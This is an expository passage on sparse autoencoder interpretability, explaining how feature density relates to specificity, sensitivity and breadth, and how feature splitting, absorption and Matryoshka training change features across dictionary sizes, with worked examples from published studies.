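If a feature activates on a random one in 1,024 tokens, each activation still gives 10 bits of information about the input because it narrows down which token this could be, but that information isn't about anything a person could name. Density therefore determines how much information an activation carries, but how much of it helps to recognise a concept depends on how specific the feature is to that concept.

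Rare features are also less informative on average, because they are seldom active. The on-off state of a feature carries 1 bit per token at a density of 50%, but only about 0.011 bits at 0.1%. This is one reason a researcher might study frequent features to learn what drives a model's behaviour on a typical input, but would prefer a rare feature when searching for an unusual event.

### Features as search terms

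Search engines have long used rarity as a measure of specificity. In 1972, the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones proposed giving a search term more weight if fewer documents contain it. The idea became known as inverse document frequency. If $n$ of $N$ documents contain the term, its simplest form is

$$\mathrm{IDF} = \log\frac{N}{n}$$

This is the formula from the previous section, $-\log d$, with documents in place of tokens. Spärck Jones presented it as a statistical interpretation of specificity, one based on how people use a term rather than on its meaning. A more general word can therefore get a higher weight. "Beverage" is more general than "tea", for example, but it probably appears in fewer documents in most collections.

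Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, applied this method to autoencoder features. They started with models that turn texts into vectors for document search, and trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token. They then treated each feature as a word and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula that combines inverse document frequency with adjustments for repeated terms and document length. BM25 commonly uses a slightly different version:

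$$\mathrm{IDF} = \log\frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}$$

In a collection of a million documents, a feature present in 100 of them gets a weight of 9.2 (using natural logarithms), and one present in 100,000 gets 2.2. A feature present in 60% of documents gets −0.4, so matching it slightly lowers a document's score.

On a benchmark of 15 collections, the method raised the average ranking score of one model, Contriever, from 0.415 to 0.474, and that of a stronger model from 0.521 to 0.526. It lowered the score of a third model, which compares texts token by token, from 0.547 to 0.500. Simply multiplying and adding up the features' activations did not work well, which suggests that giving rare features more weight helps. But BM25 makes other adjustments too, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to rarity.

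A feature used for ranking documents only has to separate a few documents from the rest, so it doesn't have to detect something narrow. Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort all of their features into three types, and found no errors when they checked 500 of its answers. Most of the features responded to a broad topic, such as archaeology or software development, even though the mean density was only 0.05% (16 of 32,768 features active). About a third responded to a particular word, such as "bridge", and about 10% to a narrow idea, such as buying.

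Some researchers give more weight to frequent features instead. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) searched models that control robots for features related to concepts such as objects and motions. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation frequency by its effect size, which is the standardised difference in its activation between tasks with and without the concept. A feature with an effect size of 2 and a frequency of 1% scores 0.02, while one with an effect size of 0.3 and a frequency of 20% scores 0.06. A concept's most distinctive feature may therefore rank low if it is rarely active.

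### Measuring breadth with label entropy

Breadth is easiest to measure when every input already has a label, as in many image collections. Let $p_c$ be the share of a feature's activating images that have label $c$. The label entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy $H$ of the labels of the images that activate a feature is zero if all the images have the same label, and 2 bits if they are spread evenly over four labels. If half the images have one label and the rest are split evenly between two others, it is 1.5 bits. $2^H$ is an effective number of labels, about 2.8 in the last example. Some researchers weight each image by how strongly it activates the feature, or use only the images that activate it most.

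Lim and colleagues describe their vision features by label entropy as well as density and mean activation. This helps because features with the same density can have very different entropies. Suppose two features are each active on 100 of 100,000 images. If one is active only on tabby cats, its label entropy is zero. If the other is active on one image from each of 100 labels, its entropy is 6.6 bits. Mean activation also distinguishes a rare feature that is strongly active when it appears from one that barely exceeds zero.

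A feature with high density must be broad. In a collection with 1,000 equally common labels, each label covers 0.1% of the images. A feature active on 1% of images must therefore include at least ten labels, so the entropy of its labels is at least $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. For a feature active on 0.1% of images or fewer, the minimum is zero, but the entropy can still be almost as high as the number of activating images allows.

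Label entropy can mislead because it depends on how fine-grained the labels are. ImageNet, a widely used collection with 1,000 labels, has more than 100 labels for breeds of dog. A feature for dogs in general could have an entropy of nearly 7 bits, while a feature for teapots and zebras would have 1 bit. Label entropy therefore makes the dog feature look far less coherent, even though it has one clear meaning and the other feature has two.

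Klotz and colleagues describe a "MonoSemanticity score" that avoids this error. It averages the similarity between the images that activate a feature, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. Dogs of different breeds look alike, so the dog feature should score higher than the one for teapots and zebras. The score depends on the model used to measure similarity, and it might be low for an abstract concept whose examples look nothing alike.

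### Cases where the inference fails

A rarely active feature can still respond to two unrelated concepts. Suppose a feature is active on all DNA sequences and all chess notation, each of which makes up 0.05% of tokens. Its density is 0.1%, the same as that of a perfect detector for a single concept with a base rate of 0.1%. The neuron whose activity best matches the Arabic-script feature is a real example of such a mixture, since it responds to several non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are good candidates for sharing a neuron because a text is usually in only one of them.

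It isn't always obvious whether a feature has several meanings or one general meaning. A neuron active on all non-English text would be a detector for one general concept. But if a neuron is active on Russian and Korean and mostly inactive on Arabic, no simple label fits. Both neurons would have high specificity for non-English text, so only sensitivity would distinguish them.

A frequently active feature can also be a precise detector. If commas make up 4% of tokens, a feature that is active on every comma and nothing else detects commas perfectly, yet its density is 4%, forty times that of the mixed feature above. Chen and Batson found that one of their ten densest transcoder features responded to commas, which suggests that models do have frequently active features with simple meanings. Such a feature is narrow if we compare the tokens it is active on, which are all commas, but broad if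 we compare the surrounding text, which could be about anything.

A rarely active feature can be broad if it represents an abstract concept that seldom comes up. Deception, for example, can occur in a fraud trial, a phishing email or a children's story, but only a small share of all text is about it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders with up to 34 million features and found some related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. They caution that knowing about lies is different from lying, so an active deception feature doesn't mean the model is being deceptive.

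Templeton and colleagues tested another abstract feature in more detail. It is active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero, invalid inputs to a function and attempts to write to a forbidden memory address. When they artificially strengthened the feature on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. The feature evidently represents many kinds of coding errors, although they suspect that other features cover other kinds. Someone who knew only that the feature was rarely active might have guessed that it detects a particular misspelling.

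A concept can be rare in one kind of text and common in another. Suppose a feature detects offers of help, which make up 0.01% of tokens on the web and 2% in conversations with a chatbot. In both, the feature is active on 90% of the tokens in offers of help and on 0.005% of all other tokens.

| Text | Base rate | Density | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.01% | 0.014% | 64% | 90% |
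| Chatbot conversations | 2% | 1.8% | 99.7% | 90% |

The feature is active about 130 times as often in the conversations as in web text. It is also more specific there, because true activations increase with the base rate while false ones stay about equally common. Similarly, a positive medical test is more likely to be correct when the disease is common. Specificity and density measured on web text can therefore both be too low for chat.

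### Why strong activations are more reliable

Raising the threshold above which a feature counts as active lowers its density and, as with the Arabic-script feature, usually makes it more specific. Its sensitivity falls or stays the same, because every token that passes the higher threshold also passed the lower one. But this compares thresholds on a single feature, and it doesn't imply that the rarer of two different features is more specific.

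Templeton and colleagues studied four features with simple interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for transit infrastructure. They collected about 1,000 activations of each feature and had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the interpretation, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Text that activated a feature strongly nearly always matched well, and the ratings fell as activations became weaker.

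Weak activations often had some connection to the concept. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on repair instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. Activation strength could represent the model's confidence, or how typical an example is. Overlap with other features could cause false activations, the autoencoder could have separated the features imperfectly, or the label could be slightly wrong.

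Whether a label describes a feature fairly depends heavily on what proportion of the feature's activations are weak. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature was on text rated irrelevant to the bridge, and estimates from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the activations. If the label fits 10%, and the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, the identity implies that the feature is active ten times as often as the bridge comes up. Its density would then be a poor estimate of how common the concept is.

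In a reply to the post, one reader argues that a fairer measure would weight every activation by its strength, because removing weak activations affects the model's predictions less. Templeton and colleagues likewise report that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without much loss of reconstruction accuracy. This is a good reason to raise the threshold when describing such a feature. However, the same reader thinks that weak activations can matter in combination, for instance if several features together represent something that none of them represents alone.

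The right threshold also depends on how the feature is used. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever its coding-error feature is active. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, while a high one would miss some errors.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied this trade-off in several models of images and text. Their main tests used directions trained on labelled examples, with no sparsity constraint. Most tokens that belonged to a concept had projections no larger than those of unrelated tokens, but a few had far larger ones. A threshold that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded worked best for deciding whether an image or text contained the concept. On one image collection, this method scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that combines specificity and sensitivity, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative.

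A threshold that misses at least 90% of the concept's tokens, and so has a per-token sensitivity of at most 10%, can still work because the task is to classify whole images and texts. One very strong token is enough to detect the concept, and most images that contained the concept had at least one.

The exception was autoencoder features, which detected concepts about equally well over a range of thresholds. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity constraint having already removed many weak activations. Similar F1 across thresholds is consistent with the finding that strong activations are more specific, because a higher threshold also makes a feature miss more examples, which lowers F1. But it suggests that using only the strongest activations improves detection less reliably for sparse features than for ordinary directions.

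### Whether rare features are less sensitive

The examples that activate a feature can't include the cases it misses. To measure its sensitivity, researchers need examples of the concept chosen without looking at the feature's activations, and these are hard to find for anything more abstract than a writing system.

Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic tried this in an informal note from July 2024. They used the four features that Templeton and colleagues had tested for specificity, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10 for relevance to each feature's concept. They then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in the passages rated 9 or 10. There were too few such passages to test the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

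The other three features were inactive in most of the relevant passages. The feature for brain sciences, for example, was inactive on a passage about how nerve fibres regrow, and the feature for tourist attractions was inactive on one describing Angkor Wat from the air. Even so, all three ranked in the top 10% of the dictionary for sensitivity to their concepts. Other features were often active where these three were not. One was active very close to the word "brain", where the brain-sciences feature was often inactive.

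A low sensitivity in this test can mean that the label is too broad. If a feature detects only academic discussions of the brain, it will miss a large share of "brain sciences" even if it works perfectly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using labels:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature.
2. Have a language model write ten new texts that share whatever the 15 have in common.
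3. Measure the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

They applied the method to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features and an average L0 of 107. Of 10,000 randomly chosen features, 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some features that were easy to interpret did not. Among the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

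Flaws in the new texts did not cause most of these misses. Human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it, and called 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% when the texts being judged did activate the feature. One known cause of such misses is absorption, in which a narrower feature activates instead of a broader one in some cases where the broader one should.

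The correlation between sensitivity and frequency was −0.06, so frequency barely predicted how reliably a feature responded to similar text. The correlation with interpretability was higher, but still only 0.24.

This result doesn't cover the rarest features. To be included, a feature had to have 15 examples in 2 million tokens, which requires a density of roughly 0.00075% or more. It also had to stay active on at least 90% of its examples after they were shortened to about 20 tokens, which excludes features that need a long context. Leaving out one end of the range can hide a relationship, so features with a density of one in a million could still be much less sensitive than the others.

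Sensitivity averaged 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Larger autoencoders have rarer features, but the gap remained when Tian and colleagues reweighted the features so that every autoencoder had the same distribution of frequencies. Something other than rarity must therefore account for the difference.

No comparable study directly relates how often a feature is active to how specific it is. The closest evidence comes from Smith and colleagues, who found that more frequently active features had lower interpretability scores. This gives some support to the usual inference that rarely active features tend to be specific. However, a frequently active feature would also score low if it had a precise meaning that was hard to put into words.

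### What a careful description should include

A description that gives only a label and a density leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the feature. It should also include:

- **The text, the unit and the threshold** used to measure density.
- **The concept's base rate** on the same text. Without it, a specificity of 50% could be a coincidence or a strong association.
- **Specificity at several activation strengths,** and the share of activations at each.
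- **Sensitivity,** measured on examples chosen independently of the feature.
- **Breadth,** with the set of labels or the similarity measure behind it.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises displays that divide a feature's range of activation strengths into equal intervals and show samples from each. If 90% of activations are in the weakest interval, such a display gives them no more space than the strongest 0.1%. Ranking the activations by strength and dividing them into ten groups with the same number in each would show what the feature usually responds to.

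When several features share a concept, measuring the sensitivity of the group makes more sense than measuring that of each feature. Klotz and colleagues do this for vision models, using images that people have labelled with attributes such as "striped belly". They first choose the feature that best matches the attribute, then add features that cover the images it missed, and stop when F1 no longer improves. The group counts as active if any of its features is active. Because other features can cover the images that one feature misses, they recommend giving specificity more weight than sensitivity when choosing each feature.

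A large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance, so they subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder gets with the same method. They also check whether the features respond to the attribute itself or to something that usually accompanies it. To do this, they create pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly, and test whether the matched features switch on and off with the stripes.

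## How dictionary size changes a feature's frequency and generality

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model can give very different densities for what looks like the same feature because one dictionary is larger. Part of the difference arises because mean density is L0 divided by dictionary size. At an L0 of 64, going from 16,384 to 131,072 features lowers mean density from 0.39% to 0.05%. The change varies by feature, however. Some broad features split into narrower ones, some develop gaps where they no longer fire, and others hardly change.

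### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on one layer and compared the features that respond to base64, an encoding that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary with 512 features, one feature seemed to be active on every base64 token. With 4,096 features, three covered roughly the same tokens. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded to base64 that decodes to readable text, though the researchers didn't see this pattern at first. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

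They call this feature splitting, and it also happens to features for the word "the". The 512-feature dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The 16,384-feature dictionary had narrower versions, including one for machine learning that made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for gravitation and field theory that made "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" more likely. Another of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the", each in a different context.

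Splitting a feature lowers density without any change in the language model. Suppose "the" in mathematical text makes up 0.1% of tokens. One feature that covers all of these tokens has a density of 0.1%. If ten equally common features divide them without overlapping, each has a density of 0.01%. All eleven features are 100% specific to "the" in mathematical text, but each narrow feature has a sensitivity of only 10% because it covers a tenth of those tokens.

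Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A small dictionary can't give every member of a cluster its own feature, so it returns a few less specific ones that together cover the cluster. The researchers suggest that a model would pack features so closely because they are highly correlated and because they have similar effects on the output. For example, several features for full stops in different contexts might all predict a space and a capital letter.

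In this account, a small dictionary is a summary of a large one. That would explain why the smallest dictionary had features active on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many features for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the prediction. The single feature seems pointless by itself, because the model could learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using this layer.

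In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the problem to the sparsity constraint. Describing a comma as "punctuation mark" plus "comma" takes two active features, but one is enough if the direction of the "comma" feature includes the punctuation direction. A large dictionary can therefore replace "punctuation mark" with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, even if the language model uses the general concept.

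These explanations have different implications for density. If Bricken and colleagues are right, the rarer features are closer to what the model represents. If the sparsity constraint causes the split, the broad feature was closer, and its disappearance is an artefact. Each explanation could be true of some features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of about a million features split into two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million. Larger dictionaries also find concepts that smaller ones miss. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

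### Feature absorption

A broad feature can also survive in a larger dictionary but stop responding to some of its examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption. Their main example is a feature for tokens that start with S:

1. The activation vector for "short" contains a direction for that word and a direction for "starts with S".
2. With a separate feature for each, the autoencoder needs two activations to rebuild the vector.
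3. If the "short" feature's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, that feature can rebuild the vector alone.
4. The general feature then has to stay silent on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include its direction twice.
5. The reconstruction is as good as before with one activation instead of two, so training favours this solution.

The general feature still activates on S-words that have no feature of their own. Someone looking at its strongest examples would see only words that start with S and have no reason to suspect that the feature misses others.

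Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Let $u$ be the "starts with S" direction and $v$ the "short" direction, at right angles and of length one, and let $\delta$ measure absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The general feature has the template $u - \delta v$ and the direction $u$. The specific feature has the template $v$ and the direction $v + \delta u$. For "short", the vector is $u + v$, the two activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

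$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

This is exact for every value of $\delta$, while the sum of the activations is $2 - \delta$, which is smallest when absorption is complete. In the proof, the specific feature's direction can become longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, its activation must rise to about 1.41 at full absorption, which is still less than 2.

To test this, they trained an autoencoder with four features on artificial data with four concepts. One concept was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed one of the rare concepts so that it occurred only together with the common one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". After this change, the common concept's feature did not fire when the rare concept was present. The feature's density was therefore 25%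 − 5% = 20%, although the common concept was still present on 25% of inputs. The feature had a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 80%.

The gap can grow with the dictionary. Suppose 8% of tokens start with S, and larger dictionaries give more of these tokens a feature of their own, which absorbs the first letter:

| Dictionary | Share of S-tokens absorbed | Density of "starts with S" | Specificity | Sensitivity |
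|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | A quarter | 6% | 100% | 75% |
| Large | Three quarters | 2% | 100% | 25% |

The feature in the large dictionary detects the same thing as the one in the smaller dictionary but misses most instances of it. Someone who saw only the densities might wrongly conclude that it detects something four times narrower.

Absorption can also be partial, so a feature's measured density depends on the threshold for counting it as active. When Chanin and colleagues let the common concept vary in strength, its feature sometimes activated at 0.22 instead of 1. Changing the sparsity constraint didn't prevent absorption, which was also clear in a BatchTopK autoencoder with no L1 penalty.

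### Absorption in language models

A token's first letter is a convenient test for real models because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to give a token's first letter after a few solved examples. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the activation vector. They then searched Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the autoencoder feature whose template was most similar to the probe.

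None of these features matched the probes. In a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, the best feature for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for variants of "short" activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe as the best feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

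They checked whether the model relies on this by setting features to zero one at a time. Setting the "short" feature to zero damaged the model's answer far more than doing the same to any other feature. After they took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, setting that feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the "short" feature.

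To measure how common this is, they counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's own features activated on it, and one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including smaller sets of autoencoders trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the test misses partial absorption and cases where several features together absorb the letter.

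The first-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The best L0 differed between letters, and for rare letters like Z it was the lowest one tested. A single L0 may not suit every feature, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspected.

### How common a concept must be to get a feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues studied which concepts get a feature. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet short prompts that each named a concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had the model write an explanation of each feature. A person judged whether any explanation specifically mentioned the concept. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

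Frequency explained much of the difference between concepts that had a feature and those that didn't. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Concepts with common names nearly always had a feature, while those with rare names usually didn't. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

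Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of live features made the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincide. By extrapolation, a dictionary would need about a billion live features before it would be likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The threshold frequency is therefore about one over the number of live features, which is far below the average feature density. If L0 were 100, the 12 million live features would have a mean density of 100 in 12 million, a hundred times the threshold.

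The counts were approximate because a search for a word like "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The autoencoders' training data also closely resembled the model's, so the experiment couldn't show which dataset determines whether a concept gets a feature.

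### Whether general features return in larger dictionaries

The 2024 results suggested that features would keep getting narrower as dictionaries grew. More recent work by Peng and colleagues challenges this. Their theory is that dictionaries learn the most common concepts first, and it also predicts that a general feature lost at a medium dictionary size will reappear at a larger one.

In an autoencoder with 512 features for a text-embedding model, one feature responded to nearly all words that start with "a". With 2,048 features, the closest counterpart responded to only 24% of words that start with "ab", 34% of those with "ap" and 39% of those with "as", and each of these groups had its own feature. With 131,072 features, a general "a" feature was active on at least 93% of each group, alongside the narrower features.

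L0 seems to be the main reason for the dip. The smaller dictionaries had 32 active features per text, and the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries to 128, the dip disappeared. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption rates are higher at low L0.

Mean feature density fell from 6.25% in the smallest dictionary to about 0.1% in the largest. The largest dictionary still had about as many frequent features as the smaller ones, but it also had many rare ones, so the features did not all become rarer by the same factor. For comparison, Peng and colleagues also clustered the texts with k-means, which assigns each text to exactly one cluster. As the number of clusters grew, the clusters all became smaller.

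It is unclear whether the same would happen inside a language model. Peng and colleagues studied only text-embedding models. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, though their largest had only about 65,000 features. The two theories also make different assumptions about the concepts' strengths. In the absorption proof, both concepts always have the same strength, so the specific feature can carry a fixed amount of the general direction. Peng and colleagues allow the specific concept to be stronger than the general one. Full absorption would then sometimes add too much of the general direction, and a feature that can't be negative couldn't subtract the excess.

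### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to change the training so that general features have to stay intact. Matryoshka autoencoders, the nested design that *Gemma Scope 2* uses, do this. For their main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

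Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. Training also uses the auxiliary loss for dead features.

Suppose the general "starts with S" feature is in the innermost dictionary and the specific "short" feature is in an outer one. If the general feature were inactive on the word "short", the inner reconstruction would lack the "starts with S" direction, and the "short" feature could not supply it. The general feature therefore has to stay active, so the "short" feature does not need to include that direction.

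Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names like "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general feature no longer responded to that name. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features also had a "Lily" feature, but its general feature still responded to the name.

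On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It used one feature on average for each first letter instead of three. It had modest drawbacks, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72% and taking about 50% longer to train. On models trained on chess, however, Matryoshka autoencoders were no better than other designs at representing the board.

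The nesting has a large effect on density. In a separate experiment with 36,864 features, Bussmann and colleagues report an average L0 of 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32 for the five nested dictionaries. Subtracting each value from the next gives the number of active features in each group, and dividing by the size of the group gives its mean density:

| Position in the dictionary | Average number active | Mean density |
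|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
| 2,305 to 4,608 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 4,609 to 9,216 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 9,217 to 18,432 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 18,433 to 36,864 | 3 | 0.02% |

The innermost 6% of features account for about two thirds of all activity. An ordinary dictionary with the same size and L0 has the same mean frequency, 0.09%, but its training doesn't push frequent features toward one end. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same general features in another training run or at another L0. A feature's place in the inner dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that its concept is basic to the language model.

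### General and specific features as nested sets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define "general" and "specific" precisely in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as the set of inputs where it is present and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. One concept is more general than another if its set contains the other's, so "starts with S" is more general than "short". A feature matches a concept exactly if their sets are the same, and the error is the share of inputs that belong to only one of the two sets.

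A feature's density is the share of all inputs on which it is active. If feature A is active only on inputs where feature B is also active, A's density can't be higher than B's. But a higher density doesn't necessarily make a feature more general. A comma feature with a density of 4% is not more general than an Arabic-script feature with a density of 0.1%, because neither is active on all the inputs that activate the other.

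One set can lie inside several others that only partly overlap. For example, "the in physics" lies inside both "the" and "physics". The sets therefore need not form a tree, and Zhang and colleagues organise them in a lattice, which allows such overlaps. A lattice fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that features sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

Requiring several features to be active at once can make a description more specific. Fewer inputs activate both a "the" feature and a physics feature than activate either one, and Zhang and colleagues show that such combinations can isolate some concepts that no single ReLU feature can. But this requirement can't repair absorption. The word "short" starts with S, but the "short" and "starts with S" features are never active on the same input, so requiring both would select no inputs. Recovering every S-word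 requires counting the group as active when any of its features is active.

Peng and colleagues used overlap to find hierarchies in their largest dictionary. They linked a broad feature to a narrower one if the broad feature was active on most of the narrow one's inputs, but the narrow feature was active on at most half of the broad one's. The broad feature also had to be at least five times as common on the narrow one's inputs as in general, which excluded features active on nearly everything. This gave 114,762 pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The method would miss a fully absorbed pair, because the two features are never active together.

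### Which comparisons of density are fair

Comparing the densities of two features is informative only if both come from the same model and layer, on the same text, with the same dictionary size and L0. The autoencoder design and activation threshold should also match, because nesting and partial absorption affect density. With an L0 of 64, a density of 0.1% is about a quarter of the average in a dictionary of 16,384 features and about twice the average in one of 131,072.

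Dividing each feature's density by its dictionary's mean density corrects for differences in mean density between dictionaries, but not for splitting or absorption. Matching features by direction isn't enough either. In Peng and colleagues' 2,048-feature dictionary, the "a" feature still pointed almost exactly along the general "a" direction but missed most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as".

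When the dictionaries have to differ, it is safer to start from a concept that can be labelled independently, such as a token's first letter or script. One can run both autoencoders on the same labelled tokens, find the group of features that covers the concept in each, and compare each group's activation frequency with the concept's base rate. If one dictionary uses a single feature and the other uses twelve, the individual densities will differ widely even if both groups cover the concept equally well.
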